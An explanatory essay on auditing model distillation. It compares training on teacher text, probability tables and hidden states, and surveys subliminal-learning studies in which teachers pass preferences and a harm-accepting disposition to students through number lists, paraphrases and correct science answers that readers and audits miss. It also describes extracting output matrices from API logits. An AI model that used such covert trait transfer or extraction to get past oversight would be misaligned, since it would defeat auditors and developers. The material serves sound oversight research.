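# Auditing distillation from text, output distributions and hidden states

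## The three training signals and what it means to audit them

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to make a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large, expensive one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and usual form, though they credited the basic idea to Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had already compressed a group of models into one. The 2015 experiments dealt with handwritten digits, speech and photographs. Developers now use later versions of the technique to help train language models such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's Ministral.

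A teacher model can pass on traits that its developer hasn't noticed or doesn't want copied, such as a preference, a skill, or a habit that appears only under certain conditions. An overseer who wants to know what the student picked up will naturally start with the training record. How much they can learn from it depends on whether the student was trained on text the teacher wrote, the teacher's probabilities for the next token, or the teacher's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally.

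### One position in one sentence

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models described in *Ministral 3* (2026) have a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. At each position in a text, the model uses everything so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and these probabilities are the model's output distribution. To compute the scores, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position. The largest Ministral 3 model has 40 layers, with 5,120 numbers per hidden state.

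Take the unfinished sentence "Her favourite animal is the". Suppose that the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 40%, "cat" 25% and "owl" 15%, and spreads the remaining 20% over the rest of the vocabulary. (These figures are invented.)

A student trained on sampled text receives only the token the teacher draws from those probabilities, say "dog". A student trained on output distributions receives the whole table, including the 15% for "owl". A student trained on hidden states receives 5,120 numbers, such as 0.83, −1.92 and 0.07, and neither "dog" nor "owl" appears among them.

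### The three losses

A loss is a number that measures how far the student is from its target, and training adjusts the student's parameters to make that number smaller. Here $c$ is the context (the tokens so far), $V$ is the vocabulary and $a$ is any token in it. The teacher gives token $a$ the probability $q(a \mid c)$, and the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives it $p_\theta(a \mid c)$.

For sampled text, the loss at one position is the cross-entropy on the token $y$ that the teacher produced:

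$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c)$$

The loss is zero if the student was certain of $y$ and grows without limit as the student's probability for $y$ approaches zero. The same loss is ordinarily used to train on human writing; here the teacher supplies the text instead. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the approach for machine translation. They ran the teacher over the source sentences, collected its translations, and trained the student on them as though they were the reference translations. They generated these translations with beam search, which looks for a high-probability sentence, and mentioned random sampling only as an alternative. In the German–English experiments, the sentence found by beam search held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, yet the students did well.

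For output distributions, the loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c)\,\log \frac{q(a \mid c)}{p_\theta(a \mid c)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and weights each token by the teacher's probability for it, which is why this version is called forward KL. It reaches zero only when the teacher's and student's probabilities agree. Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as the cross-entropy $-\sum_a q \log p_\theta$ instead. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the two expressions differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot affect, so lowering one lowers the other.

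The 2015 paper also added a temperature $T$. Both models divide their logits by $T$ before the softmax, and a high $T$ flattens the table so that small probabilities count for more. This is useful because small probabilities show what else an input resembles. A model might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse, but at the normal temperature of 1 these probabilities barely affect the loss. On a standard set of digit images, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained without regularisation on the correct labels, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's tables at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

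The owl example shows how differently the two losses act on a single position. Suppose the student already agrees with the teacher about "dog" but gives "owl" only 1%. With $T = 1$, the push on each token's logit under either loss is the target probability minus the student's probability. For sampled text, the target is 1 for the token drawn and 0 for every other.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from the sampled token "dog" | Push from the whole table |
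|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| cat | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| owl | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| all others together | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.09 |

Training on the single draw "dog" shifts the student very slightly away from owls, while training on the table shifts it strongly towards them. But the teacher outputs "owl" in 15% of draws, and the average shift over all draws from this context exactly equals the shift from the table. Sampled text is therefore a very noisy version of the same training signal, and with enough of it the student still picks up the teacher's preference for owls.

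Hidden states need a third kind of loss, because there are no probabilities to compare. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, building on an early version of Hinton's work, had the student predict the output of one of the teacher's middle layers. With a plain matrix as the connecting piece, their loss is

$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h_T - W h_S \rVert^2$$

Here $h_T$ is the teacher's hidden state at the chosen layer, and $h_S$ is the student's hidden state at a layer chosen to match. The squared double bars mean subtracting the two vectors number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. The student's vector is usually shorter than the teacher's, so the two can't be subtracted directly. The learned projection $W$, trained along with the student, converts one vector to the length of the other. The original version used a small convolutional layer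 as the projection because the models classified images.

In one experiment, the student's 11th layer learned to predict the teacher's 2nd through a learned projection $W$. After this warm-up, Romero and colleagues dropped the projection and trained the entire student on the teacher's output probabilities and the true labels. The finished student had about 2.5 million parameters to the teacher's 9 million, but was more accurate on the CIFAR-10 image set (91.61% against 90.18%). The projection adds a difficulty for auditors because a stored $h_T$ does not determine what the student's hidden state should be, which also depends on a $W$ that keeps changing during training.

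### Who uses which signal

Developers' own reports show that sampled text and output distributions are both in regular use. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the simplest recipe, in which the developers fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models for two to three passes over 800,000 text samples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes this as transferring R1's outputs into the smaller models. Google has used output distributions. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives a loss over the teacher's probability for each token and mentions that Gemini 1.5 also used distillation. For Gemma 3, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google sampled 256 entries per position from a vocabulary of 262,000, favouring those with higher teacher probability, then set the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescaled. The training sections of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026)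 call the recipe similar to Gemma 3's but don't mention distillation, so it is unclear whether Google still used it. Mistral trained its Ministral 3 base models on forward KL alone, with the older Mistral Small 3.1 as teacher, and used a stronger teacher's logits for fine-tuning. Alibaba used both signals. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "off-policy and on-policy knowledge transfer" from larger models to smaller ones, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) specifies supervised fine-tuning plus on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it.

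Hidden states appear less often in these accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, lists training on a teacher's "inner activations" among the common approaches to authorised distillation but gives no example. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, mention hidden-state alignment as an option but choose to match output distributions instead, which they call effective and simpler to implement.

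All of these developers either own the teacher or have its weights, the files of parameters that let them run it themselves. An outsider who rents a model through an API, the interface by which a company sells access to a model on its own servers, does not have the weights. The company's servers compute the hidden states and probabilities, then send back the finished text. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many closed-model APIs do not expose logits. Companies have an obvious motive to withhold them, since they would give a better signal to people who distil a model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these people may copy the model's abilities without its safety measures. Even the text is often incomplete, because companies typically obscure the full reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

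Oddly, the richer signals available to a developer with full access leave worse records for oversight than API text does. An outsider who trains on API text can keep a complete record of the signal in a form anyone can open.

### Three questions inside one word

A training run is auditable if someone stores the signal, a person can read each item, and that person can tell from the items what the student will learn. A signal may meet some of these conditions but not others.

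The obstacle to storing these signals is mostly cost. A token takes about four bytes, so a trillion tokens of text take up four terabytes, or about one hard disk. A full table of probabilities over Ministral 3's vocabulary, at two bytes per probability, takes about 260 kilobytes per position. Mistral trained these models on one to three trillion tokens, and the tables for one trillion would take up about 260 petabytes. Hidden states from a single layer would need about 10 petabytes, and those from all 40 layers would need more space than the tables.

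Hardly anyone would keep the teacher's full output distributions. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) cites the overhead of storing and moving full logits as its reason for top-K distillation, in which the student learns from only the K most probable tokens. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that a full cache grows with the size of the vocabulary, while a truncated one grows only with the number of entries kept. Its experiments go down to 15 entries out of 151,936. The other way to save space is to run the teacher alongside the student and never save its distributions. Afterwards, only the text that both models read remains, without the targets the student was trained to match. A rule that made developers disclose their training data could easily produce this text but miss the targets.

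An overseer who has the exact teacher and the exact text can often recompute output distributions that nobody stored. For Gemma 3, however, rerunning the teacher gives the full table, not the 256 entries that were randomly drawn from it. Lost text is harder to regenerate, so the teacher's text needs to be kept even if the teacher is. Ghita and colleagues had Qwen3-32B sort financial headlines into 35 classes after reasoning in writing. The model always took its most probable token, which should in principle give the same output every time, but the labels from two separate sessions agreed only about 88% of the time. Tiny rounding differences between runs accumulate over hundreds or thousands of tokens until one changes a word, and the texts diverge from there.

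Text is by far the easiest of the three signals to read, though a person can read any one sample more easily than the whole dataset. At five minutes each, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would take one person more than thirty working years. The top of a probability table is also readable. Anyone can see that "owl" has 15%, but to judge whether that is unusual, the reader needs the same table from a comparable model with no bias toward owls. The rest of the table is a hundred thousand rows of tiny probabilities that no person will look through. A hidden state can't be read directly. A person can print it, but nobody has assigned a meaning to its 2,041st number, so interpreting it requires another tool whose own reliability is then in question.

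The question about prediction is the one that matters to an overseer, and a 2015 experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows why a readable record may not answer it. They removed every image of a 3 from the set used for distillation, but the student still got 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set right. Most of its errors came from a single parameter, the bias for the class "3", which was much too low. When the researchers raised that bias to the value that worked best on the test set itself, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. In a harsher version, the student saw only 7s and 8s, and after a similar correction it classified 86.8% of all test digits correctly.

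An inspector who examined those images would have correctly reported that the set contained no 3s, and would probably have concluded that the student could not recognise one. The student learned about 3s from the tables, through the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when shown a 2 or an 8. Each table had only ten entries, so a person could have read them and seen the 3s there, and someone who understood distillation might even have guessed the result. The experiment therefore shows that the inspector had to look at the right part of the record and know how to interpret it, not that the transfer was undetectable. That is harder with a language model, whose table has a hundred thousand entries. Sampled text has no such table to check, and students have also acquired a teacher's trait from text with no evident connection to it, an effect known as subliminal learning.

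Text is therefore the easiest signal to store and read, but it isn't the best guide to what the student will learn. In the owl example, the text record for that position contains the word "dog", which is accurate and readable but useless to an overseer. The table is larger and more tedious to read, but an overseer who thinks to look for the owl can find it there.

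## How much of the teacher each signal reveals

Pythia-160M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, makes the differences between the signals easy to work out by hand. Its configuration file, EleutherAI's *pythia-160m / config.json*, lists a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one position in a text takes up this much space:

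| Record of one position | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | one vocabulary number | 2 |
| Top-32 table | 32 × (vocabulary number + probability) | 128 |
| Final hidden state | 768 × 2 | 1,536 |
| Hidden states of all layers | 12 × 768 × 2 | 18,432 |
| Full output distribution | 50,304 × 2 | 100,608 |

On average, a sampled token carries as many bits as the entropy of the distribution, $-\sum_a q(a \mid c)\log_2 q(a \mid c)$. This is at most log₂(50,304), or about 15.6 bits, a maximum reached only when every token is equally likely. For the sentence about the favourite animal, where "dog", "cat" and "owl" share 80% of the probability, the entropy is between 1.9 and 5.0 bits, depending on how the other tokens share the remaining 20%. The full table takes up about 805,000 bits.

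### Why storage size is not the amount learned

The table does not necessarily teach the student tens of thousands of times more than the token does, because the size of a signal doesn't determine how much a model can learn from it. A file of randomly generated passwords can be large, yet a model trained on it learns almost nothing that helps predict the next password. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates such unpredictable content from the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

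One way to measure what a student takes from sampled text is to count the bits that someone with a copy of the current student would still need to reconstruct each token the teacher drew. The student's own predictions supply some of the information. The rest takes, on average, about as many bits as the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, plus a small overhead. Over a whole training run, these bits form a code from which one could rebuild the finished student, so their total is roughly a ceiling on what the student took from the text.

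In the owl example, the student assigns "owl" a probability of 1% and the teacher assigns it 15%, a divergence of about 0.4 bits. A student that already agreed with the teacher would learn nothing from the same token, or from a terabyte of similar ones. How much can be learned from a file therefore depends on the student, and an overseer can't infer it from the file's size.

The full table also contains much less information than its size would allow, because of how language models are built.

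### The softmax bottleneck

The last step before the softmax is a single matrix multiplication:

$$z = U h$$

Here $h$ is the final hidden state, $z$ is the list of logits, and $U$ is the output matrix, which has one row per token and stays the same in every context. In Pythia-160M, $U$ has 50,304 rows of 768 numbers. Because $U$ is fixed, the 768 numbers in $h$ determine all 50,304 logits.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, named this restriction and treated it as a weakness. They suspected that natural language needs more varied distributions than such a model can express, and proposed mixing several softmaxes to avoid the limit. The same restriction is useful to an auditor, who can work backwards from a model's output distributions to learn about the layer that produced them.

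A toy model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers shows how. Let the hidden state be (2, 1).

| Token | Row of $U$ | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.237 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.087 |
| owl | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.644 |
| fox | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.032 |

Someone who has the matrix and the probabilities can recover the hidden state by taking logarithms of probability ratios, because the softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. Here, ln(0.237/0.032) = 2 gives the first number and ln(0.087/0.032) = 1 gives the second. The owl's probability isn't needed, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the other three already determine that it is 0.644.

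With a real model the calculation is the same, except that there are 50,303 such equations for 768 unknowns. It works only if the matrix maps no direction of the hidden state to zero and no direction raises every logit by the same amount, because the softmax cancels a shift that all tokens share. The probabilities must also be stored with enough precision. One common 16-bit format rounds everything below about 0.00000003 to zero, which would erase the probabilities of many of the rarest tokens, so it is safer to store logarithms. The calculation recovers the state after the model's last normalisation step, which rescales the vector, so its original length is lost.

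These conditions mostly hold in practice. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the outputs of Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024 spanned exactly as many dimensions as the hidden state has numbers. GPT-2 Small is an exception. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that it effectively uses 757 of its 768 dimensions. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested the recovery on seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*. They solved for the hidden state from part of the table, rebuilt the whole table from it, and got a median KL divergence from the original below one millionth.

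An outsider without the output matrix can still partly recover it. Carlini and colleagues queried OpenAI's ada and babbage models through the API and, for under $20, recovered their output matrices up to an unknown linear transformation. A refinement by the same team determines the scale and leaves only rotations and reflections unknown. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes this refinement and then looks for traces of the layer underneath. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini's team told them about the attack.

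Each model's matrix confines its outputs to a particular thin slice of all possible probability tables, so a full table works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues took one output from a checkpoint of Pythia-70M (a copy saved partway through training) and tried to fit it to the slices of several Pythia checkpoints. It fitted only the slice of the checkpoint that produced it, and not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after. An overseer with stored full distributions could use this to check a developer's statement about which teacher produced them, but could not do so with a single word of output.

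### Shortened tables and rebuilt ones

Top-K tables lose most of this information. Khanbayov and Kurban show that, when the kept probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, they determine the rest of the distribution only if K is at least one more than the width of the hidden state. Pythia-160M therefore needs at least 769 tokens. A top-32 table supplies 31 equations for 768 unknowns, leaving at least 737 directions undetermined. The signature test also fails, because almost any model's matrix will fit so few equations. The published setups that Khanbayov and Kurban surveyed kept between 10 and 128 tokens, and the teachers involved needed 14 to about 500 times as many.

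Rescaling also hides how much probability lay outside the table. In one example with a vocabulary of twelve tokens, the student's rescaled probabilities for the teacher's top four tokens match the teacher's exactly, at 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. But the student puts 60% of its total probability on the other eight tokens, while the teacher puts 20% there, and this difference appears in neither the record nor the loss.

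*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves that top-K tables give the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and proposes drawing the entries at random instead, which removes the bias. Google's recipe for Gemma 3, which samples 256 entries, resembles this method. With random draws, rare tokens can appear, though any one position still shows only a few of them.

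A developer can keep the exact table in less space by saving the final hidden state and multiplying it by the output matrix later. For Pythia-160M, this cuts storage from 100,608 bytes per token to 1,536, plus a single 77-megabyte copy of the matrix. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's training system keeps only the teachers' last-layer hidden states in a buffer and rebuilds the full logits during on-policy distillation. An overseer should ask for the output matrix along with the hidden states, because together they give every probability the student was trained on, and the hidden states are close to useless without it.

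### Does matching the table mean matching the last layer?

The full distribution and the final hidden state are therefore nearly interchangeable as records of the teacher. In training, matching the teacher's distributions guarantees that the student has equivalent final hidden states only when the match is exact. If two models of equal width give identical distributions in every context, and their states and output matrices use all the available dimensions, then their final hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear transformation.

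Real students never match their teacher exactly, and the guarantee can fail when the match is only approximate. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose hidden states are not related by any linear transformation. Both models in each pair are very confident, so large differences in the geometry of their hidden states affect only tokens with almost no probability, and KL divergence gives those tokens almost no weight.

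Could one rule this out by assuming that no token's probability falls below some floor $\tau$? In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that the squared distance between the two models' logits is then at most

$$\frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau} \times \text{KL divergence}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the floor on token probabilities can be no higher than 1/50,304, so the factor multiplying the bound is at least 24 million, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything in practice. In experiments that distilled image models, students trained on KL divergence could lose concepts that a simple classifier could read from the teacher's last layer, while students trained to match logits directly kept more of them.

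Even if a student matched its teacher perfectly at the final layer, its earlier layers could still differ. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small GPT-2 student with its larger teacher and found that the two agreed at the final layer but diverged clearly in the layers before it. Distillation on output distributions therefore pushes the student's final layer towards the teacher's, without ensuring a match, and does little to constrain how the student computes its output.

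*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's logits reveal more of what it has computed than its text does, and that its hidden states reveal more still. The study showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The answer is a single bit. The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", mainly revealed things that affected the answer, such as blur in the picture. A longer list of top logits also revealed the sphere's size and material, which the question never mentioned, and some information about the objects around it. Simple classifiers could read nearly everything about the scene from the best layer's hidden states. All of this was information about the input rather than the model's traits, and a student wouldn't necessarily learn all of it.

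### A trait that no single line shows

Suppose a teacher's trait raises the probability of one token from 0.010 to 0.012 in a certain context. An overseer who has the full output distributions of the teacher and an ordinary model in that context can see the 20% increase by comparing them at a single position.

In sampled text there are only occurrences to count. If the ordinary probability is $p$, the share of $n$ draws in which the token appears has a standard error of

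$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The gap is 0.002, so it equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.001. With $p = 0.010$, this requires $n = 0.0099/0.001^2 = 9{,}900$ draws. The ordinary model would then produce the token about 99 times and the teacher with the trait about 119 times.

Even 9,900 draws is an optimistic estimate. Two standard errors is a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, but with that many draws the teacher's count would fall short of it about half the time. Detecting the trait four times out of five takes about 21,000 draws. The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows which token to count. Someone checking the whole vocabulary needs a stricter threshold, because some of the 50,304 tokens will look unusual by chance. The expected gap reaches that threshold only at about 56,000 draws. A real corpus also rarely repeats a context thousands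 of times, so the overseer has to pool different contexts and know the ordinary probability in each.

Seeing the token once makes it only 1.2 times as likely that the text came from the teacher with the trait, and the ordinary model could have written any line that contains it. By Finzi and colleagues' measure, a student without the trait gains about 0.0003 bits per draw on average. But training adds up small updates over the whole corpus, whereas a human reads one line at a time. How well training does this despite sampling noise is a separate question.

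One experiment suggests that a student can pick up part of a teacher's trait just from how often the teacher writes each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teachers a preference for a particular animal and had them write sequences of numbers. They took the first number from each of 10,000 outputs and counted how often each number appeared. Then they had the original model, without the preference, write sequences, and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to the teacher's counts. This removed any pattern that depended on the order of the numbers or on the prompt. Across four traits and three versions of Pythia-160M, students trained on the substitute text still picked up 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's own sequences.

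The figure was only 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models tested on a preference for elephants, and Tang and colleagues note that similar manipulations in earlier work on instruction-tuned models had removed most of the effect. Simple frequencies therefore don't fully explain the effect in every model, but they carried much of the trait in the Pythia runs. A reader of the substitute text would have seen random numbers on every line, and could have found the difference only by counting them across the file and comparing the counts with those of a model with no favourite animal.

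## Traits passed on through text that does not mention them

The idea of passing on a favourite animal through lists of numbers comes from an experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, released in July 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt (a standing instruction that a model reads before anything else) saying that it loved owls, then had this teacher continue lists of numbers. They discarded outputs that broke the required format or referred to the trait, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. A person reading the training file would have seen only requests to extend a short list of numbers, each followed by a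 few more numbers below 1,000.

Cloud's team found the same effect with computer code and written maths reasoning. They also fine-tuned teachers to be broadly harmful and removed numbers with negative associations from the teachers' output, but the students still became harmful. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on the original study, have since passed on more complicated traits, including skills. They recall in *Beyond Owls* that the love of owls passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If that limit held in general, a developer could train on text from an unrelated model without worrying about hidden traits.

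The effect is less consistent in open models. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, repeated the number experiment with several animals on five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged each student's probability of naming the teacher's animal over all of training, so their figures aren't comparable with the 48 points above. On that measure, Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.1 points, Llama-3-8B gained 0.8, and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained nothing.

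The teachers then wrote out solutions to school maths problems, and only those with the right answer were kept. Gemma-3-4B gained most, at 13.3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.3, which is within the noise. For some animals the probability fell. A model that is little affected by one kind of text can evidently be affected by another. The students also got better at maths, by 23 points on average. Someone reading the correct solutions would have expected that improvement, but not the changes in the animal probabilities.

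A student can also change in ways that asking about its favourite animal doesn't reveal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that in 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers, internal representations of unrelated pictures moved closer to the teacher's trait. This happened whether the teacher loved something, hated it or merely thought about it a lot. Students of an owl-hating teacher never named the owl as their favourite, while students of an owl-loving teacher did so 9% of the time.

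### Does the student need the teacher's base model?

Models with the same base model share an initialisation (the random parameter values they start from), training text, the order of that text, size and architecture. Tang and colleagues varied these separately, using versions of Pythia-160M and of OLMo-1B, another small open model. Three published Pythia variants were supposed to have their own initialisations, but their parameters had reverted to the original's after the first training step, so the team trained two new variants from scratch.

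The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning a base model on 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with that teacher's animal (dog, cat, lion or pig, or elephant for OLMo). The teacher generated number sequences, and the researchers trained a student on 10,000 of them. For every set of student training settings, they also trained a control student on numbers from the unmodified model. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the animal after similar openings not used in training.

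Transfer between mismatched models often fails, and an average over many training settings could hide the cases where it works. The team therefore counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of models. To estimate how many would do so by chance, they shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times and recounted each time.

| What teacher and student have in common | Students tested | Beat every control | Upper limit for luck | Median gain of those that did |
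|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 6,000 | 97% | 4.3% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: initialisation but not data order | 12,120 | 47% | 3.2% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order but not initialisation | 6,000 | 16% | 4.4% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 26,879 | 19% | 2.2% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 1,050 | 86% | 5.9% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initialisation but not training text | 2,100 | 37% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text but not initialisation | 1,050 | 48% | 5.8% | 3.4 |
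| OLMo: neither | 2,100 | 37% | 4.8% | 2.5 |
| Different sizes (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 9,600 | 18% | 4.2% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 5,520 | 14% | 4.1% | 2.5 |

The limit for luck is the share that 95% of the shuffles stayed below, and gains are in percentage points over the matched control. In every row, the real count was higher than in any of the 20,000 shuffles. When the team split the results by animal, one case fell just short of significance: a preference for lions passed between Pythia models with the same data order but different initialisations.

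Subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to share a base model, or any single ingredient of one, but sharing a base model helps a great deal. In Pythia, nearly all same-model students beat every control, typically by 35 points. When the initialisation and data order both differed, fewer than a fifth of students beat every control, and those that did typically won by less than one point. Sharing the initialisation made a clear difference in Pythia even when the data order differed, but it made no detectable difference in OLMo once the training text differed.

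The failure to pass a preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to Qwen fits this pattern reasonably well. Most mismatched students in the table didn't beat the best control either, and someone who trained only a few of them would probably have concluded that no trait had been passed on.

The gains in the last column leave out the students that failed, so they overstate what a typical mismatched student picks up. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the students' general command of language. That damage can't explain the preference, because the control students were also damaged but acquired no preference, and the OLMo students were hardly damaged. The effect was also specific to the teacher's animal. In a separate check on same-model students, that animal gained 29 to 47 points, while nine other animals together lost one or two.

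A model's ability to pass on a preference is also distinct from its ability to pick one up. Tang's team compared copies of Pythia-160M saved at different stages of pretraining. Numbers generated by teachers built on the copy saved at 85,000 steps affected later copies more than they affected that copy itself. A developer who tested a teacher only on a student built from the same model could therefore underestimate what other students would learn from it.

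A reader of these files would have had even less evidence than in Cloud's experiment. Fine-tuning made many of the Pythia teachers stop early, and the five used in the substitute-number experiment averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 numbers per reply. A typical line contained a list of random numbers in the prompt and a single number in the reply.

In the substitute-number experiment, the teacher's number frequencies alone transferred much of the preference in Pythia, though less in OLMo. A further control kept the frequencies just as uneven but assigned them to different numbers of the same digit length. Transfer then fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons. It matters which numbers the teacher favours, so an auditor can't identify the trait just by noticing that a file is repetitive.

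The transfer also depended on the random numbers in the prompts, which the teacher hadn't written. Removing them from the students' prompts roughly halved the transfer. An audit trail that stored only the teacher's replies would leave out these numbers.

### Paraphrases

Few developers train a model on lists of random numbers. Gisler and colleagues instead tested ordinary sentences whose meaning was fixed in advance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 descriptive sentences unrelated to animals, and a GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased each one under strict instructions to preserve its meaning. Another model scored the paraphrases for faithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words connected with the animal.

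They trained students on 10,000 of these paraphrases and compared them with students of a teacher that had no favourite. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often, and students of the eagle-loving teacher named eagles 11.1 points more often. The increases for wolves and elephants were between two and three points. The 3.6-point increase for owls was not statistically significant.

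A reader would have seen several rewordings of a sentence about how microscopes magnify small objects. Gisler's team searched for giveaway words and found "wave" five times in the dolphin-lover's paraphrases and once in the control's, always where it made sense, such as in a sentence about sound. They ran no statistical tests on the word counts. They also had no human readers validate the paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

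In the second version of the experiment, the sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, so faint hints of affection are a much less likely explanation for the result. The dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures," and manual checks found that it had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the accepted sentences. Its students still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than students who had read a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults, although anyone who read the training file would probably have predicted a decrease.

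All of these teachers and students were copies of one commercial model, and the effect was strong for only two of the five animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result in a different model, where a preference for tigers passed between copies of Llama-3.1-8B through paraphrased text.

### Correct answers to science questions

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026; a different Tang from the Pythia study) tested a trait that matters more for safety than liking dolphins, with students built on different models from the teacher. Tang and Yen fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios to produce one teacher that was more willing to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal, and another that was more inclined to avoid it. The teachers then answered science and maths questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every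 version of the teacher could solve.

The students then took a test called ManagerBench, in which a model running some operation must choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-avoidance rates of two students depended heavily on whose science answers they had studied:

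| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 45% | 52% |

A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. The students of the two opposed teachers did about equally well on science questions held back from training, so a developer checking only whether distillation had worked would have seen little difference between them. The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on how often students complied with openly harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could easily have missed the change too.

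The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used teachers built on Mistral-Small, and it almost disappeared for Granite. But the results with the Qwen3 teachers are stronger evidence against the idea that different base models protect the student than a gain of one or two points in a preference for dogs.

A reader of the training files would have seen correct, worked answers to the same set of questions, with no harmful requests and no refusals. Someone with both teachers could have marked each position where the other teacher would have chosen a different next token. These positions made up about 2% of the total and often fell on ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "held". When Tang and Yen left them out of the loss, the gap between the two students shrank by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the same number of other positions at random made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B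 and slightly widened the gap for Granite.

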